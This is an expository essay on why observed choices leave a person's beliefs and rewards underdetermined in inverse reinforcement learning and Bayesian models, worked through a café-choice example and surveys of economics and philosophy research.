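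A network can still avoid losing accounts. In a benchmark from *Neural Architectures for Amortized Bayesian Inference* (2026), a network recovered a posterior with eight separate peaks and was faster than the Markov chain method it was compared with. *CAFE* (2026), which is closer to Maya's case, estimates what would have happened to an individual under a different treatment. In the examples shown, its predictions were sharp when the data determined the answer and stayed spread out when indistinguishable causal models gave different answers. Networks of this type usually learn from simulated cases in which the hidden quantities are known. They therefore get a training signal about ψ, but it comes from the prior that generated the simulations.

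### Networks that only fit the observations

A network trained only to give its data a high probability has no such signal. Its training error depends only on φ, so once φ is right, nothing pushes ψ in any direction. The final value of ψ depends on where it started and how the training method updates it.

A small program can fit q and v_A to Maya's choices by gradient descent, which repeatedly changes both numbers slightly in the direction that most reduces the error. With k = 1 and v_B = 3 held fixed, a program that starts with q = 0.8 and v_A = 1 finishes near q = 0.91 and v_A = 1.09, which is almost H1. If it starts with q = 0.5 and v_A = 4, it finishes near q = 0.25 and v_A = 3.98, which is closer to H2. Both results fit her choices perfectly. Each run outputs one account with no sign that another exists, and no observer has assigned a prior to either.

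Symmetric starting points can prevent a network from representing different accounts. *Latent State Utilization in Probabilistic Circuits* (2026) proves that standard training keeps a model's latent states identical if they all start out identical and follow the same update rule. The initial differences between the states therefore influence what each comes to represent.

*Counterfactual World Models* (2026) shows that the data may not determine the hidden part of a model even when the model fits perfectly, including to the results of every action. Suppose the outcome of one action is a hidden number u, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The outcome of a second action could be u in one model and 1 − u in another. Both models give the same distribution of outcomes for each action, but they make different predictions about what would have happened to the same individual if she had acted differently.

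This kind of disagreement occurs in real training runs. In *Position* (2026), a paper on machine learning in science, networks that differed only in random seed fitted held-out data almost equally well but gave different predictions for changed conditions. Adding information about the design behind the data brought the predictions much closer together. In another test, models of several kinds all had errors of about 0.003 to 0.005, yet their estimates of how strongly the outcome responds to an input could differ by as much as the size of the response itself.

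The features that researchers find inside language models vary in a similar way. Researchers often look for them with sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into simpler components. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that autoencoders trained on the same data with different random seeds often share fewer than half of their features, although common and clear features tend to be stable.

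Some methods give more consistent results. *Discovering interpretable low-dimensional dynamics using maximum entropy* (2026) presents a program that infers hidden variables and their equations from data, and it returned much the same equations from every starting point. The results of an older method, SINDy-AE, were sensitive to the starting point. Agreement between runs suggests that the answer does not depend on the starting point, but it may still depend on the method's built-in assumptions. If these always favour the same account, the runs will agree, and the assumptions act as a hidden prior. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) proposes detecting such assumptions by giving a trained model a small amount of new data and seeing how it extrapolates. Models trained to predict planetary orbits did so well, but did not extrapolate in line with Newton's laws.

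Training many networks with different seeds can reveal some of the rival accounts, but it doesn't produce a posterior. If 90 of 100 networks finished near H1, this would show that training leads there from most starting points, but it wouldn't be a reason to replace Maya's 0.60 with 0.90.

The Scientist AI is designed to avoid leaving ψ to the initialisation. Bengio and colleagues require a training objective whose only minimum is the exact posterior, for questions about both unobserved and observed matters. A component called the Explainer proposes latent statements, such as "Maya believes that café A is closed", and the predictor has to assign them probabilities. Training on these statements provides a signal that, according to Bengio and colleagues, direct training on observed statements would lack. At the exact minimum, the predictor would keep 0.60, 0.20, 0.19 and 0.01 if those were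 its priors. Before training reaches that minimum, the predictor could leave H2 out of the explanations it averages over if the Explainer seldom proposed it, much as a GFlowNet misses a solution it never tries.

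## Which predictions depend on the unidentified part

Whether it matters that a predictor has lost H2 depends on what we ask it. Some questions are about familiar conditions, such as how often Maya will go to café B next month if nothing changes. Some are about changed conditions, such as what she will do if café A raises its prices. Others are about her mind, such as which café she likes better.

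The division into φ, which the data determine, and ψ, which they don't, shows how these questions differ. For any future observation y,

p(y | D) = Σ p(y | φ, ψ) p(φ | D) p(ψ | φ),

where the sum runs over all values of φ and ψ. Under familiar conditions, φ alone fixes the probability of y, so ψ drops out and the prior for it has no effect. Under changed conditions ψ may matter, and the forecast then depends partly on p(ψ | φ), which comes from the prior. A question about Maya's mind usually asks for ψ itself.

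### Maya on a different morning

The table gives the probability that Maya goes to B under each account. The last row shows which café she values more when both are open.

| | H1 | H2 | H3 | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary morning | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| She learns that A is open | 0.88 | 0.001 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| She learns that A is closed | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.998 | 0.95 |
| A costs one unit of value more | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
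| Café she values more | B | A | B | A |

If she learns that A is open, her behaviour doesn't change under H1, H3 and M, because in those accounts she already knew. Under H2, she learns that the café she loves is available, and she almost never walks on to B. An observer with prior probabilities of 0.60, 0.20, 0.19 and 0.01 on H1, H2, H3 and M forecasts a 0.70 chance that she walks on to B, which none of the four accounts predicts. The observer who started with 0.97 on H1 forecasts 0.87. Observing more ordinary mornings would not bring the two forecasts closer together.

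Some changes cause less trouble. If Maya learns that A is closed, the accounts predict either 0.95 or 0.998, so the forecast must lie between those figures however we divide the probability. With the original prior it is 0.96. The accounts also give different predictions for the price rise, but averaging them gives 0.95, the same as H1 alone. How much the unidentified part affects a forecast depends on how far apart the accounts' predictions are for that question and how much probability the outliers have.

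M matches H1 in every row except the last. When A's price rises by one unit, its value under H1 falls from 1 to 0, and k(v_B − v_A) rises from 2 to 3. Under M, Maya's liking for money is also reversed, so she is pleased to pay more. A's value rises from −1 to 0, and she avoids A more often because she tends to choose what she likes less. If M reversed her feelings about cafés but let her dislike paying, it would predict a 0.73 probability of choosing B, and her choices after a price rise could be evidence against it. To mirror H1 exactly, M has to reverse everything Maya could care about, including things nobody has offered her yet. No change in her circumstances would then distinguish M from H1.

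### Snow on the road to the cabin

Rewards that are equivalent by shaping also lead to different predictions when conditions change. In the flat and cabin example, Maya likes being at the cabin under Reward 1 and loves the drive out under Reward 2. Both rewards predict that she sets out from the flat on 88% of days. Suppose that in winter snow blocks the road half the time, so half her attempts end back at the flat. She knows this, and her rewards stay the same.

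Under Reward 1 she now sets out on 78% of days, because an attempt is less likely to get her to the place she likes. Under Reward 2 she sets out on 91%, because she still enjoys driving and a failed trip leaves her at the flat, where she would rather be and can set out again the next day. The two rewards fit her summer behaviour equally well but predict opposite effects of snow on how often she sets out.

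Shaping adds a term to the reward that contains the transition probabilities p of the original environment. When these change to p′, the term no longer cancels completely. What remains is

β Σ [p(s'|s, a) − p′(s'|s, a)] h(s'),

which can differ between actions and so affect behaviour. For Maya's drive out it is 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) × 6 = 1.5, so in winter Reward 2 is equivalent to Reward 1 plus a bonus of 1.5 for setting out. *Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble* (2022) gives the same explanation for why learned rewards fail in new environments.

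If the reward is the logarithm of the policy, every state is worth zero whatever the transition probabilities, so the prediction stays at 88% in snow, in fog or with the road closed. An observer who used this reward to forecast the effect of snow would be assuming that snow has no effect.

Since h can be as large as we like, even a slight change in the environment can produce a large disagreement. Skalse and Abate prove that a reward inferred from behaviour under one set of transition probabilities is never guaranteed to have the right optimal policies under another, however similar the two sets are. The same holds for a change of discount factor, unless actions have no effect on what happens next. Their proof for transition probabilities uses rewards that depend on the outcome of an action. For example, a walk worth 1,002 in sun and −998 in rain is worth 2 on average if both are equally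 likely, but −18 if the chance of rain rises to 51%. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) contains a similar theorem and notes that it relies on rewards of this type.

These are worst cases, and the rewards that produce them are often absurd. If snow blocked only 1% of Maya's trips, the bonus under Reward 2 would be 0.03, and Rewards 1 and 2 would give nearly the same forecast. Another equivalent reward predicts that in that case she would set out on only 22% of days, but it assigns −500 to driving out and 1,004 to driving home. An observer whose prior favours moderate rewards can disregard that reward. A vague prior like this may be enough to forecast the effects of small changes, but forecasts for large changes depend on the details of the prior.

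Some changes are harmless for any prior. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that a reward that ranks policies correctly still does so if only the agent's starting point changes. *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that a reward is called "disentangled" if it leads to the right optimal policy under every set of transition probabilities considered. If we assumed that Maya cares only about where she is, only Reward 1 would remain, apart from an added constant. Her summer behaviour can't confirm that assumption, because Reward 2 explains the behaviour just as well.

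Better statistics don't remove the need for such an assumption. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) studies how to learn a reward in one environment and use it in another, as when a car trained on a closed test track has to drive in a city. The method, tested in a simulator of sepsis treatment, solves the equations for both environments together, which makes the result less sensitive to errors in estimating the first. But it first requires choosing one of the equivalent rewards by fixing its average in each state. If we chose Maya's reward by assuming that staying put is worth nothing in either place, we would forecast that she sets out on 94% of snowy days. With enough data we could calculate that figure very precisely, but it would still be wrong if Reward 1 were true.

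### Changes whose effects remain predictable

Economists call a question about changed conditions a counterfactual, and say it is identified if every model that fits the data gives the same answer. *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models* (Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues, 2021) shows exactly when a counterfactual is identified, assuming the observer knows the transition probabilities, the discount factor and the distribution of the random influences on choice.

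Let r_a be the list of rewards for action a in every state, F_a the matrix of its transition probabilities, and I the identity matrix. Choose any action J as a reference. Behaviour then determines the rewards of every other action relative to those of J:

r_a = A_a r_J + b_a, with A_a = (I − βF_a)(I − βF_J)⁻¹.

The observer can calculate A_a and b_a, but r_J is free. Now suppose that a change multiplies the rewards of each action a by a matrix H_a, adds amounts known in advance, and turns A_a into A′_a. The new behaviour is identified exactly when

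H_a A_a = A′_a H_J

for every action a other than J. When this holds, r_J cancels from the equation for the new behaviour, so it doesn't matter which of the equivalent rewards we use.

Adding a known amount to the reward of an action passes this test, because H_a and H_J are then both the identity matrix and A_a stays the same. Changing the transition probabilities passes only if every A_a stays the same, and the snow changes at least one of them. Reducing one action's cost by a percentage generally fails. Adding a new option passes only if its rewards and transitions are suitable combinations of those of existing options.

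One example is a firm that decides each year whether to be in a market. In truth, the firm pays 9 to enter, gets 10 from selling its equipment when it leaves, and pays a fixed cost of 5.5 for each further year it stays. One economist assumes that the equipment sells for nothing and concludes that entering costs −0.5, which means that firms are paid to enter. Another assumes that there are no fixed costs and concludes that entering costs 113.5. Both models fit the firm's behaviour perfectly. For example, both give a 73% probability that a firm outside the market enters when demand is low.

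If the government offers a subsidy of 0.9 for entering, both economists correctly predict that this probability will rise to 80%. If it offers to pay 10% of the entry cost, the true effect is the same, since 10% of 9 is 0.9. But the first economist predicts a slight fall to 72.5%, because 10% off a negative cost amounts to a tax, and the second predicts a rise to 99.8%.

Kalouptsidi and colleagues found the same pattern in data on American farmland. They estimated one model by assuming that leaving land without crops involves no switching costs, and another by using land prices instead. The two models made identical predictions about how farmers would respond in the long run to higher crop returns, but for a change resembling a fertiliser tax, the first predicted 32% more cropland and the second predicted less.

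Predictions about what happens when an option is removed often don't depend on the unidentified part either. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2025) shows that we can predict the new behaviour by treating the logarithm of the old policy as the true reward, provided the remaining options lead where they did before. Suppose Maya could no longer choose to drive home from the cabin. Rewards 1, 2 and 3 all predict that she would set out from the flat on 87% of days, slightly fewer than before.

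H1, H2 and H3 predict 0.95, 0.89 and 0.98 for a price rise, even though a price rise adds a known amount and so, by this theory, its effect should be identified. The theory assumes that we already know what people believe and how noisily they choose, which is why economists can call the effect of a subsidy identified. But beliefs and noise differ between the three accounts. Under H2, Maya expects to pay the higher price only if A is open, which she thinks unlikely, so the rise hardly affects her. Under H3, she chooses more consistently, so one unit of value changes her behaviour more.

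The effect of a change on a person's welfare may not be identified even when its effect on their behaviour is. Suppose every reward in Maya's life doubled. Rewards 1 and 2 would lead to the same prediction of what she would do next, but starting from the cabin, her gain would be 6 units larger under Reward 1 than under Reward 2.

### Agents that act on a causal model

In the cabin example, the observer knows Maya's beliefs but is unsure what she wants. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, consider nearly the opposite case. Their agent is an AI system, and the observer can see how much utility it gets, on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent always chooses the action with the highest expected utility. Its beliefs come from an internal structural causal model, which specifies how each variable depends on others and on hidden factors, and so what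 would happen if someone intervened to fix a variable's value. This setup represents the agent's behaviour mathematically and is not meant to describe how the system works inside.

Bellot and colleagues also assume that the agent is "grounded", meaning that its model correctly predicts the results of every decision in the environment where the observer watches the agent. They call the agent weakly predictable in a different environment if the observer can rule out at least one decision there, and strongly predictable if the observer can rule out all but one.

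Their main example is a medical system that chooses between treatments 0 and 1. Blood pressure is either 0 or 1, and it is 1 in 40% of patients. All of these patients recover with treatment 1, and half recover with treatment 0. Doctors want to use the system for patients who also take a second drug that sets their blood pressure to 1. Which treatment will it prefer?

The drug changes nothing for the 40% whose blood pressure would have been 1 anyway, so they contribute 0.4 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.2 to treatment 1's advantage. Nobody has seen how the other 60% respond when their blood pressure is 1. The system may believe that treatment 1 would then cure all of them and treatment 0 none, or the reverse, so their contribution can be anything from −0.6 to 0.6. The system's estimate of treatment 1's advantage could therefore be anywhere from −0.4 to 0.8. Bellot and colleagues construct two causal models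 that fit all the observations. In one, treatment 1 works for 80% of patients on the drug and treatment 0 for 20%. In the other, the figures are 40% and 80%.

In this simple case, the range is 2 × (1 − P) wide, where P is the proportion of patients who already met the new condition. If P were 0.9, the range would be 0.2 wide, and the observer could rule out a treatment if the known part of the other treatment's advantage exceeded 0.1. A new environment is therefore easier to predict if it consists mostly of situations that were common in the old one.

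Bellot and colleagues also calculate bounds under other assumptions. The table shows the resulting ranges for the advantage of treatment 1. A negative number means the system prefers treatment 0.

| What the observer can assume | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded system, everyone's blood pressure set to 1 | −0.40 | 0.80 |
| The same, but the system's probabilities may be off by up to 0.1 | −0.55 | 0.88 |
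| The same as the first row, but the system pursues a proxy for recovery | −0.64 | 0.82 |
| Grounded system, 90% of patients have a value of 1 for unknown reasons | −0.55 | 1.00 |
| Grounded system, told only that something about blood pressure has changed | −1.00 | 1.00 |

In the third row, the proxy indicates health in at least 90% of the cases in which the patient recovers. The fourth row concerns decisions about patients whose value is 1, and its bounds may be wider than necessary. Every range includes zero, so the observer cannot rule out either treatment in any of these cases. The last row reflects a general theorem that past behaviour puts no limit on an agent's preferences if the agent knows which variables have changed but neither it nor the observer knows how. Watching a system that is grounded in several environments can narrow the range. If the system ignores small differences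 in utility, the observer needs a larger advantage before ruling anything out.

Some questions about the agent's beliefs are even harder to answer from behaviour. One is whether the system believes its decisions are fair, meaning that a patient from one group would have done equally well as a member of another. Bellot and colleagues prove that the believed difference can lie anywhere in a range of width 1 that always includes zero. We can therefore never conclude from behaviour that the system knowingly treats a group unfairly, or that it believes itself to be even nearly fair. Behaviour does, however, limit what the system can believe about harm. Treatment 1 cures 60% of all patients and treatment 0 cures 40%, so the system cannot believe that more than 40% would have recovered with treatment 0 but not with treatment 1.

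This ambiguity remains even though the observer knows a great deal about the agent. People are harder to predict because nobody can observe their utility directly, they don't always choose what they expect to be best, and they are often wrong even about familiar situations. The bounds don't reflect how plausible each causal model is, but a Bayesian world model assigns each one a probability. It could forecast that the medical system will probably choose treatment 1, but in this example its confidence would come from its prior over what the system believes about patients it has never seen.

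### Forecasting for Maya and deciding for her

Skalse and Abate distinguish two purposes of IRL. One is to make a machine imitate someone, which doesn't require her real preferences, only ones that help the machine imitate her well. The other is to learn what she is trying to achieve, which does require her real preferences. M is the extreme case of this difference. A forecaster who believed M would never make a worse prediction than one who believed H1, but a helper who believed M would take Maya to café A every morning. If H1 is true, she loses 2 units of value each time. Everitt and colleagues' regret bound depends on reversals of this kind.

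Acting on an inferred reward isn't always risky. Rawat and Rust describe a system that learned travellers' preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved its route recommendations by 16 to 24%. Shaping does no harm here as long as the roads stay the same and travellers plan roughly as assumed.

But when rival accounts differ on what is good for someone, a decision can be far more sensitive to the prior than a forecast. Suppose a helper knows that A is open and must choose a café for Maya. With the original prior, the average value of A is 2.97 and that of B is 2.94, so the helper takes her to A, although B is better under accounts with a combined probability of 79%. If one percentage point of the prior moves from H2 to H1, the average value of A falls to 2.88 and the helper takes her to B instead. The forecast for an ordinary morning stays at exactly 0.88, and the forecast for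 a morning when she learns that A is open rises only from 0.70 to 0.71.

The helper could also tell Maya that A is open and let her choose. None of the four accounts implies that this would harm her, so the helper wouldn't need to know which is true.

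## Assumptions about rationality that narrow the possibilities

A helper can't always tell Maya that café A is open and leave the choice to her. To decide for her, it needs a reason to favour one of the four accounts, and what she does in the mornings doesn't provide one. Researchers usually supply the reason by assuming something about how people decide or what they believe. In a Bayesian model, such an assumption is an informative prior, which makes some accounts impossible or very improbable before any data arrive. Stronger assumptions leave fewer accounts but mislead more if they are false.

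### Choosing well, or nearly well

The strongest common assumption is that people are perfect planners. Maya's behaviour refutes it once she has been to both cafés, unless she values them equally. Much work on IRL therefore assumes Boltzmann rationality, which allows for mistakes but makes serious ones rarer than minor ones. If k has to be positive, M is impossible, because it requires a planner that favours whatever Maya likes less. The account in which she wants nothing is also impossible, since she would then choose at random. The assumption doesn't rule out H1, H2 or H3, or remove the freedom of potential shaping.

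That is good enough for some purposes. Rawat and Rust quote researchers who say IRL predicts trajectories well and guides self-driving vehicles through unfamiliar environments.

Assuming Boltzmann rationality can lead an observer to infer the wrong preferences when people repeatedly make the same mistake. Suppose Maya would enjoy café A more than B by one unit, but habit takes her to B on nine mornings out of ten. An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality with k = 1 expects someone with her tastes to go to B on 27% of mornings, and someone who likes B better by two units to go there on 88%. After ten mornings, nine of them at B, the evidence favours the second, false hypothesis by about 7,000 to 1. More mornings with the same pattern would make the observer more confident in it.

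*Human irrationality* (2021) measured this effect in simulations. Wrongly assuming Boltzmann rationality harmed reward inference far more than any of the biases did when the observer knew about them. In one example, a short-sighted agent takes a small reward nearby because it can't see a larger one further off. An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality concludes that the distant reward can't be much better than the near one. A known bias sometimes even made the agent's reward easier to infer.

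Assuming that people are rational in every situation also hides manipulation. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a system that shows people manipulative advertisements and then infers from their purchases that they really like the products. The purchases would be equally consistent with the advertisements having overridden people's judgement without changing what they want. That explanation requires a planner that is rational in some situations but not in others, so the assumption excludes it.

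### Accurate beliefs

Economists often assume "rational expectations", meaning that people's subjective probabilities match the true ones, given the information they have. In the problem with 10 states and 3 actions, this removes all 270 unknown transition probabilities. The rewards and the discount factor remain, which makes 31 unknowns, while the policy provides only 20 numbers.

If café A is open every morning, rational expectations requires q = 1 and so excludes H2. Boltzmann rationality has already excluded M, and fixing k at 1 excludes H3. Only H1 is left, although Maya's choices gave no reason to prefer it to the others. If H2 is true, the observer now believes that A is worth 1 to Maya when it is worth 10, and a helper who takes her to B leaves her 7 units worse off every morning.

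The assumption is more plausible when people get feedback. Maya turns off to A on about one morning in eight. If she expected it to be shut but kept finding it open, she would surely change her mind soon. Someone deciding whether to insure against a disabling illness gets no such feedback, and a perfect planner who wrongly believed A was shut might never go there to find out.

When beliefs are accurate, uncertainty can make preferences easier to infer. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) studies people who make yes-or-no decisions without knowing the facts for certain, and whose preferences are a trade-off between two kinds of mistake. Suppose Ines and Omar both believe the weather forecast but differ in how much they value staying dry compared with not carrying an umbrella. Ines takes hers whenever the chance of rain is above 9%, and Omar takes his when it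 is above 29%. An observer who sees their choices under many forecasts can find these thresholds and work out the trade-offs. If every forecast were 0% or 100%, they would behave identically. The paper also proves that sufficiently uncertain decisions can reveal exact preferences even when the person does not decide optimally.

The method still relies on knowing what people believe. If Omar minds getting wet 2.5 times as much as carrying an umbrella on a dry day, but thinks that rain is always twice as likely as the forecast says, he will start carrying his umbrella when the forecast chance of rain reaches 14%. An observer who assumes that he trusts the forecast will conclude that the ratio is six.

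### A short list of biases

An observer can list the ways people decide badly, rather than assume they decide well. Evans and colleagues give the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model that treats mistakes as random noise may predict the smoking very well but still be wrong about what the person values. Their own model allows for false beliefs and for both naïve and sophisticated hyperbolic discounting.

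With such a list, a program can infer that someone prefers the option she chooses less often. In one test, an agent ends up at a doughnut shop twice and at a vegetarian café once, taking a longer route to the café that avoids the doughnut shop. The model gives a probability of 0.59 that she prefers the café, and a higher one if the prior makes very noisy agents less likely. A version that doesn't allow for time inconsistency infers that she prefers doughnuts and can explain the café trip only as noise.

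Evans and colleagues compared these inferences with those of human judges. In the first experiment, 120 people knew that the agent had accurate beliefs and had already seen her go to the café twice. They gave the highest ratings to explanations in which she gave in to temptation or avoided it. In the second, people who knew nothing about her beliefs or tastes wrote their own explanations. The three most plausible kinds of explanation were the same for these people and the model, and false beliefs and unusual tastes ranked above temptation for both. Temptation ranked lower in the model because it explains the path only if the agent's utilities fall within a narrow range. In the third experiment, 27 of the 50 people who saw the three trips (54%) concluded that she preferred the café. Evans and colleagues count this as agreement with the model, but guessing could easily produce the same result.

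These experiments can't show that the inferences are correct, because the agent is a drawing and has no preferences to check them against. Evans and colleagues recognise this and call for a standard other than human judgement.

A list can also contain the wrong biases. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues imagine a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline after several sleepless nights. She underestimated the work, but if the only bias on the list is a weakness for immediate pleasure, the observer may conclude that she enjoys writing all night. A machine meant to help her might then delete the draft so that she can enjoy writing it again.

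Limited attention can also be mistaken for a preference. To compare its own method with IRL, *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) simulated drivers who may fail to notice obstacles. It then fitted a conventional model that assumes unlimited attention but can add a bonus for driving over ice. Such a model can wrongly infer that a driver who didn't notice the ice likes driving over it.

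### Learning the planner from data

Nobody has a complete list of human biases, so a natural approach is to learn the planner along with the rewards. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested this with simulated agents in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*. They assumed that an agent plans in the same way across similar tasks, which they admit is a strong assumption because people's biases probably differ between tasks. This assumption doesn't exclude an agent that always seeks the opposite of what it wants, so they also either assumed that the agent is close to optimal or included tasks in which the observer already knows the reward.

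The agents moved around random 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. Of the twelve kinds of agent, one was optimal, five were biased (naïve, sophisticated, short-sighted, overconfident and underconfident), and the other six were the same agents with Boltzmann noise added. The observer's planner was a neural network built to imitate step-by-step planning, and each method learned from 8,000 policies. To keep the planner close to rational, Shah and colleagues first trained it to imitate an optimal agent, then let it adapt to the biased agent while it inferred the rewards.

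The table shows the percentage of the maximum reward that a perfect planner would collect by acting on the inferred rewards. The last column shows how often each method predicted an optimal agent's moves after the walls had changed. The figures in that column are low partly because several moves are often equally good.

| Method | Reward collected, average of 12 agents | Moves predicted, optimal agent |
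|---|---|---|
| Assume a perfect planner | 67.0% | 61.3% |
| Assume a Boltzmann planner | 79.7% | 59.8% |
| Learn the planner from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% | 62.0% |
| Learn planner and rewards together, starting near rational | 86.4% | 63.6% |
| Learn planner and rewards together, without that start | 2.6% | 72.4% |

The last row shows that without the rational starting point, the program predicted moves better than any other version, but the rewards it inferred were almost useless. The same happened with all five biased agents that had no random noise. The starting point had worked as a prior, and the data did not replace it. In this experiment, a model that was good at forecasting someone's choices would have been a poor guide to deciding for her, even though nobody had constructed a reversed account by hand.

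Shah and colleagues were cautious about the method because their network planned imprecisely. With an exact planner, they collected 98% of the reward when inferring an optimal agent's goals, compared with about 87% for the learned planners. They concluded that this loss was much larger than the benefit of adapting to biases. However, their results favour learning more than this conclusion suggests. The exact planner did very well with most of the noise-free agents, but it collected only 9% with two of the noisy ones and averaged 72% over all twelve. These results come from small simulated worlds and 2019 networks, and better planning networks would reduce the loss from imprecision.

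### People who are still learning

A person may also choose badly because she hasn't yet found out what she likes. Abdel Sadek and colleagues give the example of someone who tries several kinds of film before discovering that she prefers thrillers. The observer sees what she watches but not how much she enjoys it. What the observer can infer depends on how she learns.

One possibility is that she is a "no-regret" learner, whose average regret per choice shrinks towards zero. Her regret is the enjoyment she has lost by not choosing the best option from the start. The observer can do nearly as well as she does by predicting that whatever she chose last is best. If her total regret after T choices is at most f(T), an observer who follows these predictions loses at most 1 + f(T) when the state doesn't change and rewards are between 0 and 1.

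However, the observer can't learn how much she likes the other options. Suppose she picks the same film genre every evening. She has no regret whether that genre is worth 1 and all others 0, or all genres are worth the same. No method can get close to both sets of values, so any method's total error grows in proportion to the number of evenings for at least one of the two sets.

A learner who chooses noisily reveals more about her values. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that she follows a Boltzmann policy based on her current estimates, and that these estimates approach the true values. If the observer knows how consistently she chooses the options she estimates to be better, the logarithms of how often she has chosen each option give the values up to an additive constant. Under suitable conditions, the average error shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number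 of choices.

Suppose Maya is new in town, knows that A is open, and goes to each café half the time for 100 mornings. From then on she goes to B 88% of the time. The true difference in value is 2, with k = 1. This method's estimate of the difference is about 1.7 after 1,000 mornings and 1.96 after 10,000. But if she had tried A on a bad day and never gone back, her estimates would not approach the truth, and the guarantee would not apply. Abdel Sadek and colleagues conjecture, but haven't proved, a similar guarantee for the divergence between the policy implied by the observer's estimates and the one implied by the true values.

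### How wrong the assumed model may be

All these models are wrong to some extent, so it would help to know how much error is acceptable. Skalse and Abate answer this for several models. They suppose that the observer assumes one planner while the behaviour comes from another, then ask whether the inferred reward still has the right optimal policies or, as a stricter test, still ranks all policies correctly.

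Assuming a perfect planner allows no error by either standard, except in a trivial environment with one state and two actions. Assuming a Boltzmann planner allows more error. It leads to the right optimal policies exactly when the real person takes every action with nonzero probability and takes the best actions most often in every state. Her other choices can follow almost any pattern.

Under this assumption, the observer in effect treats the most common action in each situation as the best one. If Maya usually leaves her keys behind on rainy Fridays, the observer will infer that leaving them behind has the highest reward. A helper relying on this assumption can correct her occasional slips, but it will treat her habitual mistakes as what she wants.

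The Boltzmann model can have the wrong value of k and still rank all policies correctly, but it tolerates no other error. The same is true of the softmax planner that allows for its own future randomness. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds a similar tolerance when the observer can choose the environments. A wrong k only rescales the reward. If a slightly wrong reward explains the demonstrator's behaviour in every environment, what the observer learns transfers about as well as the demonstrator's own skill. This result doesn't cover demonstrators who never make random mistakes.

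Errors about beliefs or patience are much more dangerous. Skalse and Abate measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.5 means the two are almost unrelated. They prove that an arbitrarily small error in the assumed transition probabilities or discount factor can produce an error of about 0.5 in the inferred reward. The theorem covers every model in which shaping, or spreading reward differently over outcomes, leaves behaviour unchanged.

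Maya's flat and cabin show how this can happen. Her discount factor is 0.5, but suppose the observer thinks it is 0.55. The observer could then fit her behaviour exactly with a reward of −22 for driving out, 21.6 for staying at the cabin, 43.6 for driving home and 0 for staying at the flat. A helper who planned with this reward and her true discount factor would keep her in the city, although she likes the cabin.

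If the observer assumes that only the place matters to her, the same mistake does little harm. The inferred value of a day at the cabin is 2 divided by the assumed discount factor, or 3.6 instead of 4. This helps explain why Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reached a more hopeful conclusion. They assume that exactly one reward fits the data best, and in their experiments the unknown part of the reward is a single number.

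They also prove a negative result. For any set of observed actions, a person's true behaviour can differ very slightly from the assumed model and still lead to an enormous error in the inferred reward. In their example, someone with unusual tastes is vastly more likely to choose one particular action, and that happens to be the action the observer sees. Such a person is hard to take seriously. Hong and colleagues exclude cases of this kind by requiring "strong log-concavity". Roughly, as an option becomes more rewarding, people don't begin to avoid it again. The expected squared error in the reward is then at most

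(2/c) × the average divergence between true and assumed behaviour,

where c measures how strongly the condition holds. For false beliefs about how the world works, the bound on the divergence grows in proportion to the error but also contains 1/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount factor. Going from a discount factor of 0.9 to 0.99 therefore makes the guarantee a hundred times weaker.

Their simulations included agents who underestimated how often they would slip, cared too little about the future or had not finished learning. Ten people also played a game about landing a spacecraft, and many crashed because they misjudged gravity. The researchers trained a program to imitate these people, then used it to infer where the landing pad was. The error in the inferred location shrank steadily as the assumed model came closer to how the players behaved.

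Skalse and Abate object that a unique best-fitting reward is rare in practice, and that Hong and colleagues leave open when their condition holds. Both objections are fair, but Skalse and Abate's own theorems concern the worst case over all rewards, and an observer who can exclude strange rewards may do much better. For example, they prove that no continuous model is safe against tiny changes in behaviour, because two people who choose the cabin 50.1% and 49.9% of the time may have opposite preferences. As they point out, this matters only for people who are nearly indifferent. Improving the model of human planning is therefore worthwhile mainly when the observer also has good reasons to restrict what people might want.

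### Charity

The same problem arises in the theory of language. In *Radical Interpretation* (1973), Donald Davidson asked how someone could understand a speaker of a completely unknown language. Whether the speaker accepts a sentence depends on what it means and on what he believes, so the interpreter has one observation and two unknowns. Davidson's answer was the principle of charity, which requires the interpreter to assume that the speaker is mostly consistent and right by the interpreter's own standards.

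David Lewis, in a paper of the same title (1974), listed several constraints that an account of a person should satisfy. The beliefs and desires it attributes to him must give him good reasons for what he does, and they should be ones we might have had if we had lived his life. This version of charity tolerates more error than one that assumes accurate beliefs. If café A is open but Maya has seen a "closed" sign in the street every morning, Lewis's constraint favours H2, because anyone in her place would think it was shut.

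If we only try to make people as rational as possible, we end up with an absurd account of them. No account makes Maya more rational than the greedy one, in which she wants to do everything she does, including forgetting her keys. Lewis later argued similarly in *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983) that fitting attitudes to behaviour leaves interpretation radically indeterminate, so we also need presumptions about what people are likely to believe and want. If all the known constraints still allowed two quite different accounts of someone, he would have concluded that we had not yet found all the constraints. Davidson was less troubled by the remaining indeterminacy, which he compared to the choice between Fahrenheit and Celsius. That comparison fits rewriting H1 in different units, but not choosing between H1 and H2.

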